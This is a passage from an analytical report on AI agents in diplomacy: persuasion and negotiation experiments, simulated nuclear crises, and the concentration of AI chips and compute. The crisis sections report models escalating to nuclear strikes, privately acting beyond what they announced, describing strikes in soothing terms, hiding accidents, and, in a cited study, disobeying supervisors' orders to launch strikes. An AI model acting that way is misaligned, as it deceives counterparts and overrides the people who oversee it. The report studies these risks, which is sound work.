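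This makes the result weaker evidence about negotiation. Delegations often take days to answer a proposal and have experts to check it. They also know the other side wants something from them, so they are likely to discount its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test face-to-face talks, and they acknowledge that experienced negotiators or politicians might have done better than the persuaders they recruited.

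The findings may matter more for winning support at home. If two parliaments' demands leave no room for a treaty, either government, or a foreign one, could use AI to persuade the voters behind them. AI might change people's actions as well as their opinions. In another experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

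But the effects had faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again, in most cases about ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. A campaign might therefore get a treaty approved in a vote, but the treaty might have little support once people felt its burdens, unless the persuasion continued.

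### Whether the stronger model gets the better deal

If better models win better terms, a lead in AI would also be a lead in negotiation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

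Opus agents sold the same items for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents did and bought them for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for what sellers had originally wanted.

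The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as the others did, and of the 28 people whom each model represented once, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. This was a small pilot among the company's own staff, but governments could easily make the same mistake, because a trade ministry can see the terms its agent obtained but not those a better agent would have obtained.

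Liang and Xu also found that the stronger model had an advantage when both models came from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 52.3 per cent of the gains when it bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent as the buyer.

Models from different companies did not fall into a simple ranking. The next table shows the buyer's share of the gains when the study's best models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with each other and with copies of themselves.

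| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Each of these models achieved over 98 per cent of the possible gains when it negotiated with itself, so all three were good at finding valuable deals. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took a large share of the gains as a buyer and gave away a large share as a seller. A government that chose its agent by general ability could miss a weakness like this, and a rival that had tested the same model would know how to exploit it. Newer versions may behave differently, so this knowledge could quickly go out of date.

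The parties' circumstances mattered more than the choice of model. In negotiations between models from different companies, buyers got 80.6 per cent of the gains when the seller was in a hurry and 46.1 per cent when the buyer was. That difference of about 35 points is twice the 17-point difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini as buyers.

If the 17-point difference carried over to the province example, it would be worth 3.4 points, because the bargaining range is 20 points wide. The owner of the better model would benefit from using it, especially if it negotiated thousands of trade terms a year, but the other side would still have to agree to each one. Better bargaining could make an unequal world somewhat more unequal, but it could not by itself give anyone strategic control.

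### What would show skill at making treaties

Agents in these experiments usually start with a list of what each outcome is worth to them, which ministers rarely have. The rules also fix what the agents can bargain over, whereas a diplomat can bring in another country, add an unrelated issue or leave a clause vague. Agreements in the experiments need no parliament's approval, and the parties usually have no past quarrels and no need to deal with each other again. TradeWar comes closest to reproducing a lasting relationship, since its agents can remember who failed to deliver.

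A convincing test would put these difficulties back. Experienced negotiators and AI agents could each negotiate the same fisheries dispute, with instructions from officials who disagree about how many jobs to give up for a cleaner sea. The talks would last for weeks, and either side could propose unforeseen terms. People playing the two parliaments could reject the agreement. If they approved it, it would run through several simulated years, including one in which the fish stocks collapsed and cheating became tempting. The same parties would then have to renegotiate it.

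The agents would have to match the experienced negotiators on how much the agreements that survived were worth to the side each agent represented. They would also have to face people and unfamiliar models that were free to bluff and to hide commands in their messages. If two copies of one model bargained only with each other, they might look skilled just because both tend to split things evenly.

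Success in such a test would justify a trial with real but limited agreements, such as annual fishing quotas or landing rights for airlines. Officials could negotiate similar agreements without AI and, after a few years, compare which ones both governments had kept. Even a good record on these agreements would be weak evidence about how AI agents would bargain under threat of war, which researchers have so far studied mainly through simulated crises.

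## How AI agents behave in simulated crises

An agent with a good record of negotiating fishing quotas could behave very differently when war is close. A government would want to know how an agent behaves in a crisis before letting it negotiate or advise in one, and would want to know the same about its rivals' agents. Researchers can't test this with real armies, so they give AI models control of simulated states and record what they do.

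### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three AI models play the leaders of two nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), and Beta had more army divisions (140 to 16).

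Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, publicly announced what it intended to do, and privately chose what it would really do. Both sides' actions then took effect together. The 30 options ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only written descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each one a hidden score between −95 and 1,000. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was wider. A lead of five points won the game outright.

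Random accidents made the crises harder to control. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, even if it was only a threat, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only that side learned that the change was accidental.

### How deadlines reversed the results

Four of Payne's seven scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other three could run for up to 40 turns. The table shows how many games each model won, excluding the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

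| | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back even as it lost ground, and its opponents learned that they could safely push further. Its win rate rose from 0 to 75 per cent when games had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons or made its gravest nuclear threats in every game with a deadline, but in only one of six without. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. It had reasoned that it had no later turn in which to recover and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

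These percentages come from very few games, and the mix of opponents also differed. GPT-5.2 faced Claude in three of its four games without a deadline but in only three of its eight games with one. The results between those two models are more convincing. Claude won all three of their games without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 won all three with one. If they had been evenly matched throughout, a reversal that complete would have happened only about 3 per cent of the time.

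However, the deadline may not have been the whole cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Running the same story with and without a deadline would better isolate the deadline's effect.

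One game shows why the reversal should worry a foreign ministry. GPT-5.2 played Gemini in the scenario where the losing government would fall, with a deadline at turn 20. For 18 turns, GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out. On turn 18, it threatened a nuclear strike but launched only a conventional assault. From this pattern, Gemini forecast another conventional attack. Instead, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an attack on Gemini's capital and cities.

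Gemini had judged its opponent by its record, as diplomats do. Even after ten years of calm dealings with an agent, diplomats might therefore know little about what it would do when its government had to act immediately or lose the chance. People can change under pressure too, but officials can learn from centuries of human crises, and they have almost no experience of how agents behave in a crisis.

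### Warnings, accidents and missing concessions

Claude's announcements were less reliable when the stakes were higher. For actions up to moving nuclear weapons forward, it did roughly what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Beyond that point, it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time at any level, so its opponents could not tell when to believe it.

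Threats seldom worked. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent backed down on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. Even in those cases, we cannot tell whether the threat helped without knowing how often opponents backed down when nobody had threatened them.

At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's instructions prompted the models to consider telling the other side that an accident had occurred, but none did, and the opposing models treated the accidents as deliberate. This is a bad sign for crisis diplomacy, because a hotline can stop an accident from becoming a war only if someone is willing to admit the accident. The silence may have been rational, though, since a state that had attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident.

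Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the most peaceful action any of them took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all choices.

### What the 95 per cent figure means

People have used the tournament's best-known figure, 95 per cent (20 of 21 games), to describe both nuclear threats and nuclear strikes. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats in the title, but also quotes Payne as saying that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets. Payne's paper uses the figure both ways.

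Both sides made nuclear threats or went further in 20 of the 21 games. Claude and Gemini did so in every game they played, and GPT-5.2 did so in all but one.

The figure for nuclear use is also possible but less certain. Payne counted a game as nuclear use if either side took an action with a hidden score of 450 or more, the level of a limited nuclear strike. The game GPT-5.2 played against itself never got past nuclear signalling, so 20 is the highest count consistent with his other results. But two options above 450, scored 850 and 950, are only threats to destroy the enemy's cities. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no one used one later in those games, as few as 17 games may have included an actual strike.

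That would still be most of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer and happened three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of the scenario in which it expected to be attacked. GPT-5.2 caused it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated. Claude often threatened it but never carried it out.

### What the rules encouraged

Payne's game gave the models nothing to negotiate over. Each side could gain territory only at the other's expense, and the side with more territory at the end won. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but players lost no points for ruined cities. When losses from war don't count against the players, Fearon's bargaining range disappears, and a player who wants to win has no reason to settle. The models were clearly responding to the score. With a lead of 3.98 points, Claude wrote that it was "close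 to total victory".

Claude won every game without a deadline partly because the territory rule rewarded the side that took the more severe action. A game that deducted points for casualties might have ranked the three models differently.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, Payne told the models that appearing weak would cause a cascade of allies to defect. In another, he told them that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model trained to follow instructions would probably act on such cues, so the briefings may explain the absence of concessions as much as the models' own tendencies do. But the briefings did not make escalation inevitable. Two copies of GPT-5.2 given the same warning about allies played for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Advisers also tell real leaders that backing down would be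 a disaster, and the leaders sometimes back down anyway.

Accidents could only make an action more severe. At a 10 per cent risk per turn, a side that took ten nuclear-level actions had a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Real mistakes can also make an action less severe, as when a unit fails to receive an order to attack.

Finally, the rules left little room for diplomacy. According to Payne's description, each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted, so a warning could affect later turns but not the action it was about. The models also could not propose a settlement, ask for a pause or bring in a mediator. The tournament is therefore better evidence of how these models behave once talks have largely failed than of whether they could have made the talks succeed.

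OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, and Payne expected that newer versions might behave differently. He considered 21 games enough to show the major patterns but too few to measure all of them reliably.

### Earlier warnings and comparisons with people

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of simulated nations that could make trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or a nuclear attack. Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, in which stronger reasoning did not reduce such risks and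 models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

Results like these are hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

A later comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), gives a less alarming picture. It used four exercises that instructors had already run with students at American universities. Three concerned the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth concerned a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students had represented a country or an organisation and chosen one economic, one security and one political action per round from short menus. The researchers gave the same material to six models,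 including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.

The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The menus had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models were therefore little or no better than chance at reproducing the students' choices. This doesn't show that the models chose badly, since two groups of students might also have disagreed with each other.

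All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students also escalated, with choices in the middle of the range. Some of the escalation probably came from the scenarios, which worsened over time. Throughout, the models explained their choices in cooperative terms, often citing stability, coordination and reducing risk. GPT-5.2 used similarly soothing language in Payne's game when it called its nuclear strikes "strictly limited". A minister who read only an agent's explanations could easily miss how much its recommendations had escalated.

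### Where the simulations agree and conflict

Deadlines also made war more likely in a much simpler game. In the basic version of Chupilkin's game of attack or restraint, the agents did not know how long the game would last, and 65 per cent of games ended in war. When he told them that it would last exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first round.

Several agents spelled out the reason. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so each side does better by attacking. Both sides know this in round nine, so restraint then can't secure peace in round ten, and they do better by attacking in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Payne's deadlines worked differently, because the losing side had less and less to lose as the end approached. Governments set deadlines for several reasons, such as to stop a rival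 from stalling, but both experiments suggest that governments should be careful about setting them for agents.

Chupilkin also found that adding a third agent to games with no known end raised the share that ended in war from 65 to 81 per cent, mostly because more than one agent attacked at once. Many real crises involve allies and neighbours, so tests with only two sides may understate the risk of war.

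Which models appear dangerous depends on the simulation. Across all versions of Chupilkin's game, GPT-5 went to war in 96 per cent of games and Anthropic's Sonnet in 33 per cent, and Sonnet started no wars in the basic two-player version. In Payne's tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of nuclear strikes or beyond in 86 per cent of its games, more often than either rival, while GPT-5.2 showed restraint until a deadline approached. The two studies did not use all the same model versions, but the difference in rules probably mattered more. Chupilkin told his agents that mutual restraint was better than mutual attack, whereas mutual restraint earned neither side anything in Payne's game. A ministry that chose an agent because it was peaceful in one simulation could find it far more aggressive in another.

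Wording can change the results as much as rules do. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated the dispute over American pressure to acquire Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future brought escalation back almost to its usual level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9 per cent of games, and only three of the eight models ever achieved this. This figure does not measure how often the games stayed peaceful, since the United States could also have left Greenland alone.

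Adl and Williams then used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to its own gain, fairness, returning good or bad treatment, respecting norms and keeping commitments. This goes further than a benchmark published in 2025 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which measures how often models escalate in a range of crisis scenarios. Such a benchmark can cover many situations with little effort, but if it tests only a single decision in each crisis, it can't reveal a model that holds back for 18 turns and then launches a nuclear strike.

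If a few sentences about international law can make an agent less likely to escalate, its government can easily make it safer. But someone in that government could just as easily add a sentence about a closing window of opportunity, which could have the opposite effect. A rival would need to know the agent's current instructions to predict its behaviour, and would have no simple way to check them. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a Cold War treaty that banned one type of Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, but restraint in an AI model produces no comparable signal for them to measure.

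### Why statecraft is hard to test

Few researchers have tested AI on the work of foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records of research on AI and related policy, published between 2018 and April 2026. A keyword search narrowed these to 1,370 candidates, which they assessed with help from AI models, and only 12 qualified. Five dealt directly with real-world statecraft, including the experiments by Rivera and Lamparth and a study of bias in territorial disputes. The other seven used games as a substitute, mostly the board game Diplomacy.

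The count is probably too low. It was based on titles and abstracts, and the five direct studies include neither Payne's tournament nor the CSIS benchmark, although both appeared before the search ended. The tiny percentage is also less informative than it looks, because most AI research has nothing to do with foreign policy. But even if the true number were five times as high, only about 60 studies would address a use of AI that could affect whether countries go to war.

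Pozniak and Sania think the shortage has causes that more effort alone would not remove. One is that foreign policy has no fixed list of moves. Unlike board game players, diplomats can even negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules. Another is that nobody knows the right answer. If an agent advises a government to give way and there is no war, no one can rerun the crisis to see whether standing firm would have worked as well. The other side also does its best to hide what it wants.

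Governments also have several goals, which can conflict. An agent's advice might protect an alliance but damage exports and lead the government to lose the next election, so two ministries could reasonably give it opposite grades. Records of real negotiations would be the most useful test material, but states are especially unwilling to release them. The companies that supply the models also have commercial reasons not to disclose failures.

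Pozniak and Sania therefore propose testing narrow tasks within a ministry's work, with a person responsible for each decision, rather than giving agents a single score for skill in diplomacy. For example, testers could give an agent that looks for signs of escalation old or invented cases with some deliberately misleading evidence, then check how often it raised false alarms and whether its stated confidence was justified. An agent that drafts options for a minister would have to include some that do not escalate the crisis. Payne's models might well struggle with that, since they never used any of their eight possible concessions.

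Each test would ideally compare officials working alone, the AI working alone and the two working together. Critics might object that any scoring system turns political judgement into a technical matter. Pozniak and Sania accept that better tests could also help governments build agents that are better at coercion and deceit. They also acknowledge that governments may already run such tests in secret. Secret tests could improve a government's own decisions but would not reassure a rival that never saw the results.

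## How concentrated AI is and how long a lead lasts

If only a few companies can build and run the best AI models, many governments are more likely to rely on the same one, and a flaw in how it behaves in a crisis would matter more. The arguments about dominance and about control by a few companies both depend on this concentration. The dominance argument also depends on the leader staying ahead long enough to use its lead. Researchers have measured both how concentrated AI is and how long leads last, and the results differ a lot between chips, data centres and finished models.

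### Chips and the machines that make them

To print the finest circuits, chipmakers need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only company that sells them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines to make Nvidia's AI chips. American export controls restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and hardware, doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. Until then, it expects SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does.

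Advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The American lead in AI therefore depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. China depends even more on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in semiconductor supply.

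Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Nvidia accounted for roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of their computing capacity. Installed chips reflect several years of sales, so a new competitor's growth takes time to show up in these shares. The most important new competitor is Google's own chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. That is twice the computing power Broadcom shipped in the previous quarter and roughly a third of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in an average quarter this year.

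Huawei, China's leading designer, is much further behind. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 per cent. This comparison covers only the chips' theoretical computing power. It leaves out software, where Nvidia is also ahead, and how well many chips can be linked into one system, where Huawei is most competitive.

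### Computing power by country

In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues. Their data cover only some of the world's AI supercomputers. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little is public about China's data centres.

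Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records and production data instead of a list of known machines. By this estimate, 72 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers have supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. The American share of each year's new supply was between 60 and 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data.

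China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number, so the average chip there was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Customs records are a poor guide to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A chip's location also doesn't show who uses it. A Chinese company can rent a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there, but in a count by country those chips would be listed under Malaysia.

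### Who owns the chips

Counting by owner avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100-equivalents. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, less than any of the largest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

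The figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If Google's 5 million are a quarter of the world total, that total is about 20 million. The median estimate would then raise China's share from just over 5 per cent to about 9 per cent, and the highest would raise it to 13 or 14 per cent, still well below Google's quarter.

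The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, whoever owns it. The five developers in its table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or about 30 per cent of the world total. Much of the rest is used to run other companies' services or to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

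### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is calculated by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding up the results. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, five equal companies score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the American competition agencies class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

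The next table works out the index for the computing power that the five developers used.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

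The estimates are uncertain, but the result is fairly robust. Google DeepMind may have used as much as 2.5 million, which would raise the index to about 2,450. The index depends far more on how the market is defined. If the market is all the world's AI computing power, the five developers add only about 210 points to the index, because each has less than a tenth of that power. The narrow market is better for judging who could train the next frontier model, and the broad one is better for judging who can run AI at all.

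The index also shows that AI is far more concentrated by country than by company. In Epoch AI's count by country, the United States alone contributes 72² = 5,184 points. In the count by owner, Google contributes 625, and the next four companies, if they are about the same size, contribute 529 between them. If the other owners are small, the total is about 1,150. A foreign ministry that wants computing power can choose among several large suppliers, but most of them answer to the American government.

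The index treats companies as independent, but some of these companies depend on others. Google competes with Anthropic and also supplies it. SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to both. If an owner kept its chips for itself, a developer that rented them could drop down the table within months.

### Spending on the next data centres

The companies that own most of the chips are also buying most of the new ones. After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their plans at between $720 billion and $740 billion by the end of October. They spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

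The total includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out other large buyers such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs forecasts of about $764 billion in spending for the five largest American companies in 2026 and $102 billion for the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

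This spending now exceeds what most of the companies earn. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent about $45 billion more than they took in, and investors responded by cutting about $900 billion from the four companies' market value. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. America's growing share of new chips therefore depends on investors being willing to wait for a return. If investors lost patience, the United States would keep its existing chips but add to them more slowly.

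### Models, revenue and users

The American lead looks smaller in finished models. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe 3. This count gives every notable model equal weight, regardless of how good it is.

Heffernan cites a later comparison from Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model scored 1,503 in Chatbot Arena's user ratings in March 2026 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. That 39-point gap means users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. But which chatbot answers users prefer is weak evidence about strategically important abilities. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, was well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

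Revenue is much more lopsided. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Adding Google and Microsoft would widen the gap. But revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because many are cheap or free to download. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models have often been among those that process the most text.

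OpenAI serves around a billion people, but nobody can comparably count the users of open-weight models, because their makers can't see who runs them. For example, a ministry that installed one on its own servers wouldn't appear in any company's user count.

### How long a lead lasts

A new leader on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index stays at the top for a median of about seven weeks. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models were between four and seven months behind on cyber tasks. Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in January.

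These lags are short given how much more computing power American companies have. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China but leads by only about 6.5 months, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports. The institute attributes much of this mismatch to distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. According to Heffernan, it would expect a lead of about 13 months without adversarial distillation, which is distillation against the wishes of the company whose model is used. China denies American accusations that its developers do this.

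A company can make distillation harder by restricting access to its best model, but it then gives up revenue that could pay for the next one. A company with a military use in mind might accept that loss.

The gap between public releases can also understate a developer's real lead. Suppose one developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a competitor finishes an equally good one in September and releases it immediately. The releases are four months apart, but the first developer had the ability eight months earlier. If the competitor is the one that holds its model back, the gap can overstate the lead. As developers restrict access to more of their strongest models, comparisons of public models will become less informative.

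### Turnover among the same few makers

Whether a seven-week lead means that nobody controls AI depends on who takes the lead next. If three American companies took turns leading for seven weeks each, each would lead a third of the time and everyone else would never lead. The concentration index wouldn't register these changes even if the companies traded market shares each time the lead changed. For example, if OpenAI and Google DeepMind exchanged all their computing power, their rows in the table would swap and the total would stay at 2,219.

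Frequent changes in which company leads limit what a single company can do. A customer that dislikes one supplier's terms can soon get an equally good model from another. If disarming a rival took three months, a company with a seven-week lead would lose that lead before it finished, unless it had kept its real progress secret.

However, it matters little to the United States whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has the best model, because all three are American companies that American courts and officials have authority over. The national lead has lasted for years, although DeepSeek's R1 briefly came within five points of the top American models on Arena in February 2025. Seven months would also be long enough to carry out the three-month plan.

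An American government would still have to get the companies to cooperate, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that their cooperation isn't guaranteed. But it has more suppliers to choose from than a foreign government would, because it can turn to any American developer without another country's permission.

### What export controls have done

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that complied with the rules, such as the H20, which Washington later restricted too. In January 2026, Washington loosened the controls and began considering applications to sell the stronger H200. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies in May, but the deals stalled because the Chinese authorities had not cleared them, according to Forkast.

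The controls on lithography machines and memory may matter more, because they limit what China can make for itself. Epoch AI thinks memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output might stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China supplied that year would raise it to only about 11 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can produce, but still projects that Huawei's computing power will fall to 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027.

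It is harder to say how much of the gap between the countries comes from the controls. In Pilz and colleagues' data, China's share of supercomputer performance rose from about 20 per cent at the start of 2019 to about 40 per cent in early 2022, then fell to 15 per cent by March 2025. The timing of the fall fits the controls, but the earlier rise may reflect gaps in the data, as they acknowledge, and the huge growth in American spending would have reduced China's share even without the controls.

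The controls have also helped Huawei at home. It expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, as Chinese companies look for alternatives to Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Critics can argue that the controls are strengthening the competitor they were meant to hold back. Supporters reply that any chip Nvidia sells to China reduces the supply for American buyers. The Institute for Progress argues that the 250,000 H200s Nvidia made for China probably took manufacturing capacity that would otherwise have supplied American customers.

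Until recently, Chinese companies could legally get around US export controls by renting chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies could still rent chips there.

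ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's computing power, and a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models. Such figures are uncertain: in April, ChinaTalk put the first at over a third. It thinks the rule could extend the American lead in computing power by six months if the Commerce Department enforces it, but doubts that the department will.

America's lead in models would probably grow by less than its lead in computing power. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, which is four doublings, would give a 13-month lead in models without adversarial distillation, or a little over three months per doubling. If China lost a third of its usable computing power, the American advantage would rise from 16 times to 24, a little more than half a doubling. This would add about two months to the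 lead in models, or about one if distillation kept letting China recover half of that gain. The estimate is rough because each doubling may not add the same amount of time.

### Power from adoption

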